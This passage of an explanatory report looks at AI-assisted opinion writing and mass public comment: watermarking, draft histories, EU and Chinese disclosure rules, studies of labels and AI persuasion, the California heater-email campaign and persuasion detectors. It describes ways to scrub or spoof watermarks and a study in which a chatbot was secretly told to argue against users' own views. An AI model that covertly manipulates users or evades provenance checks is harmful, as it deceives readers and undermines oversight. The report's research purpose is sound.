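| E, AI drafted from notes | Mark, if she kept most of the draft | The model chose most words |
| F, AI wrote everything | Mark | The model chose every word |
| Resident wrote in Polish, AI translated | Mark | The model chose every English word |
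| F, then thoroughly reworded by hand | No mark | The resident replaced the model's choices |

A watermark can fail to show whose argument an article makes, which is what an editor cares about. The translated article makes the resident's own case but carries as strong a mark as version F, while version B takes its case from the model and carries none. Anthropic says that a watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Public relations staff could add a watermark to a press release written by a person just by having Claude clean it up or translate it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Whether a clean-up leaves a detectable mark depends on how much of the wording it replaces.

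A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short for the mark to be detected, someone may have edited it, or it may come from a model or region where the company adds no mark. Each test also checks for only one company's key, so Anthropic's detector could find no mark in an article written by ChatGPT. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such tools could give people false confidence in content that seems genuine. A detector that reports "no mark found" is less likely to cause this mistake than one that reports "human".

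Anyone who wants to avoid watermarks can also run a model without them. Companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek publish the weights of some of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so people can run these models on their own computers. The watermark is usually added by the program that chooses the words, so even if a company watermarks text from its own service, a user who runs the model with a different program leaves no mark. Puccetti describes such models as an additional challenge for watermarking.

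Puccetti distinguishes scrubbing, which removes a watermark, from spoofing, which attaches one to content the model didn't write. For example, someone could ask a chatbot for a harmless article about the pool, change a few words so that it accuses the mayor of theft, and publish it with the watermark still detectable. Making a watermark harder to scrub makes this kind of spoofing easier, because the watermark has to survive edits. Detecting a watermark in an article therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote a disputed sentence in it.

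Companies have a reason to keep their detectors away from the public. Li told 樊 that people with unlimited access could keep rewording and resubmitting a text until the detector no longer found the mark. Li expects textGrain to be useful mainly against people who paste in AI text unchanged. In persuasive writing that could still be a large group, because many people don't edit what a chatbot gives them.

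### Does marking make the text worse?

Some criticism of watermarks concerns the writing itself. In *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, Hale (2026) reports that researchers found watermarking could change how a model behaves and make it less secure. In *On AI Text Watermarking*, Erz (2026) thinks many of the arguments in this debate are wrong about the effects of watermarking. Both can be right, because the effects depend on the watermark's design.

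A watermark that favours or excludes part of the vocabulary has a drawback. Li Chen and Kim, two AI safety researchers, tested one that restricts which words a small model may use at each step. Perplexity rose from about 3.8 to 4.2 over 173 Wikipedia prompts, which suggests that the watermark sometimes pushed the model towards words it would otherwise have been less likely to use.

SynthID-Text can be set up so that every word keeps its original probability on average, as in the tournament above. Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini responses, nearly 20 million in all, and found no significant difference. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests, and OpenAI and Mistral report no meaningful loss on standard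 benchmarks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell marked models, but Puccetti, in a study for the Commission, also concludes that marking does not significantly lower quality.

The probabilities are correct on average over many possible keys, but a company uses a limited number of keys. In some designs, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so a person who asks the same question twice may get much the same answer. Li explains OpenAI's solution with the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The choice of word therefore stays partly random, and OpenAI limits how much the watermark may reduce that randomness. Mistral deals with the same problem by choosing among several hidden sets of keys for each request.

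Fixed keys may also help explain findings like those Hale reports. If a model would refuse a borderline request nine times out of ten, a key that settles every choice could make it comply every time with one particular wording, even though the average refusal rate across all keys stays the same. Such a change matters much less for an opinion article than for safety rules. For 500 letters from one campaign, the larger concern is that a design with too little randomness would make the letters more alike, which would, if anything, help an official notice them.

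### Logs kept by AI companies

A company could keep a log of what its model writes and search it for a match with a submitted text. A log can be more informative than a watermark because it could show the resident's whole exchange with the chatbot, including the arguments in version B. But under the Code, logging is optional and insufficient by itself, and any log is limited to the model's output. That output would still contain the arguments the chatbot suggested, though a search for matching wording would miss them if the resident had put them in her own words.

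Under the Code, companies that log text should also give users control over what is stored and for how long, and protect journalists' sources. These conditions make logs less useful as evidence, because someone who plans to deceive a newspaper can delete the log first. Logs work better inside an organisation that runs its own system. Puccetti expects schools to make more use of closed AI systems whose logs tutors can read, and a campaign office or a newspaper could do the same for its staff. Those logs would not cover a guest writer who used a private chatbot account.

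### Records of human writing

The records described so far document what a model did, so none of them can show that a person wrote without AI. To show that, an author needs a record of her own work.

The simplest record is a draft history. Word processors such as Google Docs save earlier versions of a document with the time of each change. If the resident pasted in a finished article, the history would show 300 words added at once. If she wrote it herself, it would probably show sentences being added, moved and deleted over an hour or an evening. A keystroke log is more detailed and records every key she pressed, every deletion and the pauses between them.

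Neither record proves that the ideas or the wording are hers. She could read version F on her phone and type it into the document, which would take about eight minutes at 40 words a minute. Steady typing with few pauses or corrections would look suspicious, but she could add both, and software can also imitate human typing. In version B, the log would show real composition because she did compose the article. A detailed history therefore makes the simplest deceptions harder but doesn't rule out more careful ones.

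How much a history should change an editor's mind depends on what share of honest writers, and what share of dishonest ones, could produce one. In the previous section's example, a detector's flag raised the odds that a guest article had AI help to 18 to 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of unaided writers can show a convincing history but only 5% of writers who had AI help can. If the author shows one, the odds fall by a factor of 16, to about even. If she can't, they rise to about 86 to 1.

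That increase is a danger for honest writers who have no history to show, such as people who draft on paper, dictate, or type straight into an email. An editor who comes to expect histories will suspect them more. In the invented example, these writers are one in five of those who wrote unaided.

Keystroke logs also reveal a lot of information unrelated to AI. They contain the sentence a writer deleted because it was unkind, the name of a source she decided to protect, and the hours she works. Typing rhythm can help identify a writer and may reflect an injury or disability. Writers may also be more cautious if they know an editor might read every line they delete, and on an opinion page that harm outweighs the benefit of the logs.

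Draft histories are much less of a burden if the author keeps them on her own computer and shows them only in a dispute. An editor could then ask for only the two or three relevant versions. This is practical for one disputed article, but an official with 500 letters has no time to read 500 histories and would lose many genuine correspondents by demanding them.

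## Disclosure rules and the effect of labels

A watermark or draft history helps an editor investigate an article after doubts arise. Disclosure rules require the author or publisher to tell readers upfront that AI was used. Current rules differ widely in whom they bind and how much AI help they cover, and the main European rule exempts most of what newspapers print. Labels seem to change what readers think of the author more than what they think about the issue.

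### What the EU requires of publishers

Besides the marking duty for AI companies, the EU's AI Act sets a disclosure duty for "deployers", people and organisations that use AI systems in their work. Under Article 50(4), deployers who use AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The duty covers text published since 2 August 2026, even if a model wrote it earlier.

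The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Private letters to an official don't count, even if there are 500 of them. Informing the public includes passing on opinions as well as facts. Matters of public interest can be local, and one of the Commission's examples is a summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. An opinion article against closing a public swimming pool is therefore the kind of text the rule covers.

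The resident who wrote the article is not a deployer under the Act, which excludes people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". She is writing for herself, unpaid. A freelance journalist, a campaign office or a consultant hired to save the pool would be a deployer. The newspaper probably wouldn't be one if it only printed what she sent, because the guidelines leave out organisations that only pass on other people's AI content. It would become one if its own editors ran her article through a chatbot.

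Even a deployer is exempt from the duty if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval is not enough. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

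Newspapers that edit properly already meet these conditions. If Santiago Schnell's column on AI cheating had appeared in a Dublin newspaper, the newspaper's editing would have exempted it whether ChatGPT had refined a few arguments or written every word. The rule applies to text that nobody has checked. The Commission's examples include a website that posts AI articles on EU policy without review and a self-published AI book on climate change.

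The exemption makes sense for news, where an editor who checks the facts and takes responsibility for them protects readers from the most likely harm. It fits opinion articles less well, because much of an opinion article is argument, which an editor can't verify in the same way, and readers may care whose judgment they are getting. For example, an editor can confirm that a pool had 40,000 visitors last year without learning whether the writer or a chatbot judged that number important.

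### How publishers document the review

The Code of Practice turns this exemption into a commitment for the publishers that sign it. The European Commission says the Code adds no duties beyond the Act. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Every other signatory needs an internal policy that gives the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and describes the measures and staff that ensure review before publication. Signatories do not have to record the review of each text.

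*EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Cooley's comparison of the drafts, explains that the first draft required deployers who relied on the exemption to log the date of review, an approval reference and file identifiers. The second draft, of March 2026, dropped this requirement. The change spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but an authority that wants to know whether anyone reviewed a particular article may now find only a general policy.

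By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the part of the Code that applies to deployers, according to the European Commission. They include the Lithuanian news sites 15min, Delfi and Lrytas, several Greek news sites, Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and some advertising agencies.

### One label for different degrees of help

The first draft of the Code also asked deployers to classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" and to disclose each differently. The second draft "completely removed" this distinction, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). Cooley's lawyers think classifying everything would have been a significant burden. It would also have been hard to classify content correctly, since a person and a model can both contribute to the same sentence.

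The final Code restored a weaker form of the distinction. The European Commission offers free icons that read "AI generated", "AI modified" or just "AI". In its tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the icons better when they carried a word such as "modified". But only the letters "AI" are compulsory. The Code encourages signatories to add whether AI generated or modified the text, and to explain what it modified. A polished article like version D can therefore carry the same label as a fully generated one like version F. The label goes near the headline or elsewhere at the top, and a publisher may label only the part that AI produced.

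It is less clear how much AI help publishers can use without needing a label. The exception for standard editing is in the rule for AI companies, and Article 50(4) has no such exception. For AI companies, the European Commission's guidelines count grammar correction and minor polishing as standard editing if they leave the style and meaning unchanged. Publishers can reasonably hope that the same standard applies to them, but the guidelines' examples of translation leave this uncertain. The guidelines list AI translations among the minor changes that AI companies need not mark. Yet they also list an AI-supported translation as a publication that avoids the label because a person reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed one would need it.

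### Rules in China, Florida and at the *Washington Post*

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, reach much further than the European rule. They cover text and make no exemption for human review. Chatbot companies must put a visible label on generated text and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Anyone who posts AI content online, including private individuals, must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Platforms check for hidden labels and mark posts as AI-generated if they find one, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces of AI.

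Copying text into a post usually removes its metadata, so in practice the Chinese system depends on users declaring AI use or platforms suspecting it. A platform that judged by writing style would make the same kinds of errors as detectors, and its mistaken labels would appear next to authors' names.

In the United States, state laws on AI in political advertising mostly cover fake pictures and recordings. Florida's 2024 law requires a disclaimer on a political advertisement with AI content only if the content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened and was made to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. The law covers "other digital content" besides images, audio and video, so it does not exclude text outright. But a campaign email written with a chatbot to argue for lower taxes needs no disclaimer, because it doesn't depict anyone doing anything.

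Newspapers can set stricter terms because nobody has a right to be published in them. The *Washington Post* asks guest writers to confirm that they used neither AI nor editing software. Taken literally, that rules out even an ordinary grammar checker.

The table applies three of these rules to the pool article. The column for the campaign office assumes that its staff produced the article with AI and posted it on the campaign's website without review.

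| Version | Resident's article in an EU newspaper | Campaign office's post in the EU | Resident's post on a Chinese platform | Could a *Washington Post* guest honestly confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaided | No label | No label | No label | Yes |
| B, AI supplied the arguments | No label | Probably no label | Probably no label | Unclear |
| C, AI corrected the grammar | No label | Probably no label | Unclear | No |
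| D, AI polished the prose | No label | Label if AI changed the style or meaning | Probably a label | No |
| E, AI drafted from notes | No label | Label | Label | No |
| F, AI wrote everything | No label | Label | Label | No |

None of these rules clearly covers version B, because they all concern the text, which she wrote. A newspaper that cares where the argument came from, as Paul Gigot does at the *Wall Street Journal*, would have to ask about it separately. The campaign office could also avoid the label in every row by having a knowledgeable staff member check the facts and approve the post, provided the campaign takes legal responsibility for it.

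### Do disclosure rules bind only the honest?

A common objection is that such rules cannot work because nobody can catch those who break them:

1. Some people who use AI would rather not disclose it.
2. A rule changes their behaviour only if breaking it is likely to cost them something.
3. Breaking it costs them something only if someone can show that they used AI.
4. Nobody can show this from the finished text.
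5. So disclosure rules change nothing except for people who would have been open anyway.

There is good evidence for the first premise: Russell and colleagues found disclosures in hardly any of the newspaper articles they checked. The second is weaker, because some writers admit to using AI when asked directly. Stanley Druckenmiller did so when a reporter asked, and two of the three writers whom James Taranto questioned described how they used it. Keeping quiet is easier than lying, and a rule like the *Post*'s removes that option. It won't stop a determined liar, but many people who don't mention their AI use are not determined to lie about it.

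The third premise leaves out evidence from outside the text. Employees see how their office produces its articles, and a former employee may have saved the instructions the office gave the chatbot. The European Commission points out that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act may complain to the authorities. There are no such witnesses when a resident writes alone.

The fourth premise is true of versions B and C, often true of D, and false of an unedited version F, which the best detectors catch almost every time. So the argument is strongest for light help and for people who work alone. There are several ways to enforce a disclosure rule against organisations that publish a lot of AI text, even if single articles are hard to judge.

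An authority can audit a whole outlet. Suppose a website labels 40 of the 2,000 posts it publishes in a year, while a detector's results, corrected for its known errors, suggest that about 600 are AI-generated. That leaves about 560 AI-generated posts without labels. The estimate doesn't identify them, but the publisher would have to explain the gap. Under Article 50(4), it could lawfully reply that it reviewed all 560, so the audit can only start an inquiry.

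The next step is to ask for documents. According to the guidelines, deployers who haven't signed the Code may get more requests for information about their labelling. Without logs of individual reviews, the most useful evidence may be the number of staff. If a website posts 100 AI articles a day and checking the facts in each takes half an hour, the checks take 50 hours a day, so two editors can't have done them all, regardless of the site's policy. Staff numbers would be much less useful against a campaign that posts one article a week, because it could easily have reviewed them all.

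Watermark checks can give stronger evidence about a single text, because the key holder knows how often the test is wrong. A newspaper with access to watermark detectors could test a guest writer's statement that no AI was involved. This would mostly catch guests who paste in a watermarked chatbot's answer almost unchanged. Style-based detectors have no settled role in European enforcement. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that they are not yet considered reliable enough, and the Code makes them optional.

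Finally, a large enough penalty might deter people even if the authorities rarely catch anyone. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. Suppose two publishers each have a 5% chance per year (an invented and probably high figure) of being investigated and fined the maximum.

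| | Large publisher | Small website |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €1 billion | €200,000 |
| Maximum fine | €30 million | €6,000 |
| Expected fine per year | €1.5 million | €300 |

If labels cut the small website's income by 1%, it would lose €2,000 a year, far more than the €300 it risks by not labelling. The cap is fair to small firms that make mistakes, but it weakens the deterrent for the publishers most likely to post AI text that nobody has read. Higher fines, however, would require stronger evidence.

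So the objection is weaker against the European rule, which mainly binds organisations, than against a rule for individual authors. An editor who asks guest writers for a promise relies mostly on their honesty. The promise may still be worth asking for, since it takes little effort and influences careless writers, but it should not give the editor much confidence in any one article.

### Does a label weaken the message?

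Enforcing disclosure rules matters only if labels do some good. One hope is that readers will resist a message more if they know AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message about it, and rated their support again. The topics were geoengineering, importing prescription drugs, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors.

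*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which only the label varied among people who read the same message. One group was told that an expert AI model trained in US policy had written it, another that a human expert trained in US policy had, and a third saw no label. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed the label, compared with 89.3% in the human-label group. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points.

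| Comparison | Difference in final support | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label, only people who believed their label | −1.82 points | −3.74 to +0.10 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The comparison with no label matters most for policy, because ordinary human writing carries no label. Even at the unfavourable end of the range, an AI label would have reduced the message's effect by 1.73 points, less than a fifth. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Among older participants, however, support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

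The experiment had no group that read an irrelevant message, so part of the 9.74 points could come from people adjusting their answers because they had just read an argument and faced the same question again. That would not affect the comparison between labels. More seriously, the label described the AI as an expert, whereas the European icon just reads "AI". The researchers also chose topics on which few people have firm views and used only one message per topic. The result is good evidence that a label doesn't eliminate persuasion, but weaker evidence about the effect of a bare label on an article about abortion, for example.

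Other experiments have found that labels do reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI than when the same arguments were attributed to a human, especially an expert. But Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, and a reader can rate an argument lower because AI wrote it and still come away agreeing with it.

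A review of health communication, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. It also describes an experiment with 554 people in which a conversation with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and reduced it more when people thought they were talking to a human.

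Labels can even make people more receptive. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people arguments against their own position and attributed the same text either to AI or to a person. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that people were more open to the opposing argument when they thought AI had written it, because they assumed that AI was better informed, less biased and not trying to persuade them. That assumption is wrong about a chatbot that a campaign has instructed to argue its case, so a campaign might want to add the label. Being open to an argument doesn't mean agreeing with it, but the result shows that some readers do not take "AI" as a warning.

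The Code describes the label as information about a text's origin, not about whether the text deserves trust, and it contains no promise that labels will protect readers in this way. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI labels on social media, draws on research in which labels about a post's harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation than labels about its AI origin.

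### What disclosure costs the author

Labels have a clearer effect on the author's reputation. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report thirteen experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar found a similar effect when they told people that AI had written a friend's message. One study in the 2024 survey found that people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that AI had written the advice, though they rated the advice just as highly and were just as likely to use it.

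This penalty varies a lot by setting. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, people read messages from strangers and decided how much money to entrust to them. Disclosing AI help mostly didn't change the amounts. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, also found that readers didn't distrust AI text when they knew its origin. A systematic review of journalism, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, concludes that there is no uniform penalty. In the studies it covers, readers often found labelled articles as credible as others, but trust in the producer was more likely to fall than rise.

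Disclosure therefore mainly hurts authors who need readers to trust them personally. A campaign that posts anonymous arguments has little reputation to lose, and its arguments will probably work about as well with a label as without one. A resident who signs her own name and admits that a chatbot polished her English may lose some of the goodwill that makes people listen to a neighbour. She may also give up trust she would have gained by staying silent, since Röttger and colleagues found that readers who didn't know about the AI trusted writers more when it had helped them.

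### Text without a label

Labelling some texts may also change how readers see unlabelled ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, cite fact-checking research in which labelling some false news stories as false made people more inclined to believe false stories without a label. AI labels could have the same effect, because readers may take a missing label to mean that a person wrote the text. *Unspectacular Feed* offers some evidence from an experiment with images. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims that the images illustrated, but people also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. Whether opinion articles would show the same pattern is unclear, since readers can weigh an article's arguments for themselves.

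The risk grows if few people comply. Suppose that 30 of 100 articles on a website are AI-generated and the website labels 10 of them. Of the 90 without a label, 20 are AI-generated, or 22%. A reader who used to suspect every article a little, and now suspects only the labelled ones, would judge those 20 less accurately than before. The European exemption adds to the confusion, because human-written articles, AI-generated articles that someone has reviewed, and articles that private individuals generate with AI can all lawfully go without a label.

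### "AI-edited" and "AI-written"

Much of the penalty seems to come from readers' assumptions about how labelled text was produced. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because they assumed that AI had done everything without human involvement. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a random sample of UK adults also thought a text was less accurate when it carried an AI label, though the label had limited wider effects. If readers assume full automation, the label "AI" alone misleads them about version D, where the resident supplied the arguments and the first draft.

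*Unspectacular Feed* describes a study of detailed news disclosures that covered the use of AI, human oversight and who was accountable. The disclosures had the benefit of making readers check sources more, but they also lowered trust and subscriptions, even though participants preferred detailed notices. Long explanations may remind readers how much could have gone wrong.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) comes closest to comparing the labels "AI edited" and "AI written". It used six news articles, three on politics and three on lifestyle, and had ChatGPT make two versions of each, one with very small changes and one with much heavier AI involvement. One notice told readers that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The design resembles the choice a newspaper faces, but the two versions also differed in wording. Isolating the label's effect would require putting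 "AI edited this article" and "AI wrote this article" on the same text.

Until someone does, a short notice that names the task is probably the best choice for the pool article, such as "The author used AI to correct the grammar" for version C or "AI drafted this article from the author's notes" for version E. It keeps readers from assuming that AI did everything, without the length that seems to put them off. Readers would still have to trust the notice, since a resident who had a chatbot write the whole article could use the same notice about grammar.

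## Defences against AI-produced persuasion at scale

Disclosure covers one text at a time, but an official with 500 letters needs to know how many people are behind them. With a language model, one person can produce thousands of texts. They can also generate many drafts and keep the best, which *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech most likely to work. A campaign can use a model to tailor its messages, so that a parent gets one about swimming lessons and a pensioner gets one about taxes. The model can also answer objections for as long as the other person keeps talking. Javaid (2026), in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, reported that US campaigns were using bots, taught to sound like the candidate, to exchange personalised text messages with voters.

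Volume can sway an official who counts letters, but tailoring and conversation have to change the mind of the person reading.

### How well AI persuades in conversation

Early experiments tested fixed articles. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues compared articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns with articles by OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. GPT-3's articles were persuasive, and more so when a fluent English speaker improved the instructions or picked the best results. In some conditions, they were as persuasive as the originals.

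Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested live conversation with much newer models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

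| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of these, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

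The AI's advantage came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. A newspaper's 300-word limit removes this advantage, so the result applies more to campaign bots than to opinion pages.

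Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

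When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, the human persuaders' effect on opinions was too small to detect, and neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### How often the conversation happens

People in these experiments were paid to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people aren't. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the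 subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Treatment | Shift on a three-question scale | Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

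The 1-point difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from −1.6 to +3.7. The shift on the three-question scale is small but probably real.

Covert argument had so little effect partly because many people never saw it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Among those who did, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark in a chat about something else contained less argument, typically 54 words on basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

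The contrast between 1 and 21 points probably overstates the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation, and the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up had mostly faded within a year. In the experiment, the researchers chose a topic on which few people have fixed views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which helped the chatbot. But they told it to be restrained, and a company that let its chatbot be blunter might achieve more.

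A campaign therefore has to consider reach as well as persuasive power. Suppose a bot moves opinion by 13 points among people who talk to it for 15 minutes, but only 2% of voters will do so. Average opinion then moves by 0.26 points, or by 0.04 if the effect fades to 1.9 points before election day. This could matter in a very close race, but it is a much smaller threat than a 13-point shift across all voters. Tailoring messages to particular kinds of voters does not seem to add much, since Velez and colleagues describe its effects in existing research as similarly modest.

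Mass emailing doesn't face this limit. A board member who receives 20,000 emails on the same side of an issue sees apparent public support for it, even if there was no conversation and no voter changed their mind.

### What a defender needs to know

Defences against these methods differ in what someone has to find out before they can work.

| What the defender must know | Typical defence | What happens if people edit the text or use a model without a watermark |
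|---|---|---|
| The text is AI-made | Filter or label | The defence often fails |
| The text manipulates | Software that detects persuasion | Authorship doesn't matter, but softer wording can defeat it |
| The sender is a real, distinct person | Identity check | Nothing changes |
| Many messages share a source | Sending records, monitoring of AI accounts | Sending records still work, but a model run on a private computer escapes monitoring |

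In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had used it to run the campaign.

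Despite that headline, the reporters write that it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using it for these emails, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI to personalise messages. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Klink says that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge.

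There is better evidence that some of the emails were not from the people named on them. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three knew nothing about them. So between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails (2% to 99%) were unauthorised, which is too wide a range to estimate the size of the problem.

### Checking whether AI wrote the text

A detector would have helped the agency very little. Many public comments are too short to classify, and longer ones would evade detection if someone edited them or used a model without a watermark. More importantly, a flag would not distinguish a resident who asked a chatbot to help with her own complaint from a company that used her name without permission. A clean result would not rule out forgery either, because someone can write a letter without AI and sign it with 500 names.

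Discarding flagged comments would also exclude people with good reasons to use AI, such as a disability or weak English. California's legislators faced this problem in writing SB 1159, a response to the heater campaign and similar cases. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reports that the bill's author, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, asked how a small local government could find "three or four real human beings" among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours.

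The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. Under the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" for the purposes of the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and public comment. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than an ordinary person would. Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. Whether someone has complied therefore depends mostly on who took part and how often, and very little on whether AI wrote the text.

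Two of its provisions still depend on knowing whether AI was involved. Agencies may check for AI with the free tools that the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires large AI companies to offer, but that act doesn't cover text, so the tools may not help with an email. The ban on pretending applies only to people who use AI to do it. If it had been in force during the heater campaign, a prosecutor would have had to disprove CiviClick's denial to show that the three disowned emails broke the ban, even though emails forged by hand would have misled the board just as much.

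According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill because it feared that an agency could declare someone to be an AI and ignore them, and that officials would have to interrogate people to find out whether they were human. Oakland Privacy also opposed it, objecting that it gave officials no clear criteria for deciding. The committee then added the protection for people who use AI for their own comments. That meets part of the objection, but officials still have to decide which comments qualify.

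### Checking whether the text manipulates

Software can also look for persuasion itself, regardless of who wrote the text. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested this with Persuaficial, their collection of about 65,000 AI-generated texts in six languages. They built it from human texts that earlier researchers had labelled as persuasive: news articles, posts by diplomats on X, and arguments from r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers ran their secret experiment. Four models then paraphrased each text, rewrote it to persuade more subtly or more strongly, or wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary.

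The researchers asked the same four models whether each text was persuasive, without giving them any examples. The F1 scores below are for the texts based on English news articles.

| Model used as detector | Human original | Subtle AI rewrite | Stronger AI rewrite | New AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74 | 40 | 81 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 46 | 81 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76 | 65 | 82 | 86 |
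| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 65 | 80 | 81 |

Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that labelled every text persuasive would find all of them and be right half the time, for an F1 of 67. All four models scored below 67 on the subtle rewrites. On the Reddit arguments, none scored above 67 even on the human originals, before any AI rewriting.

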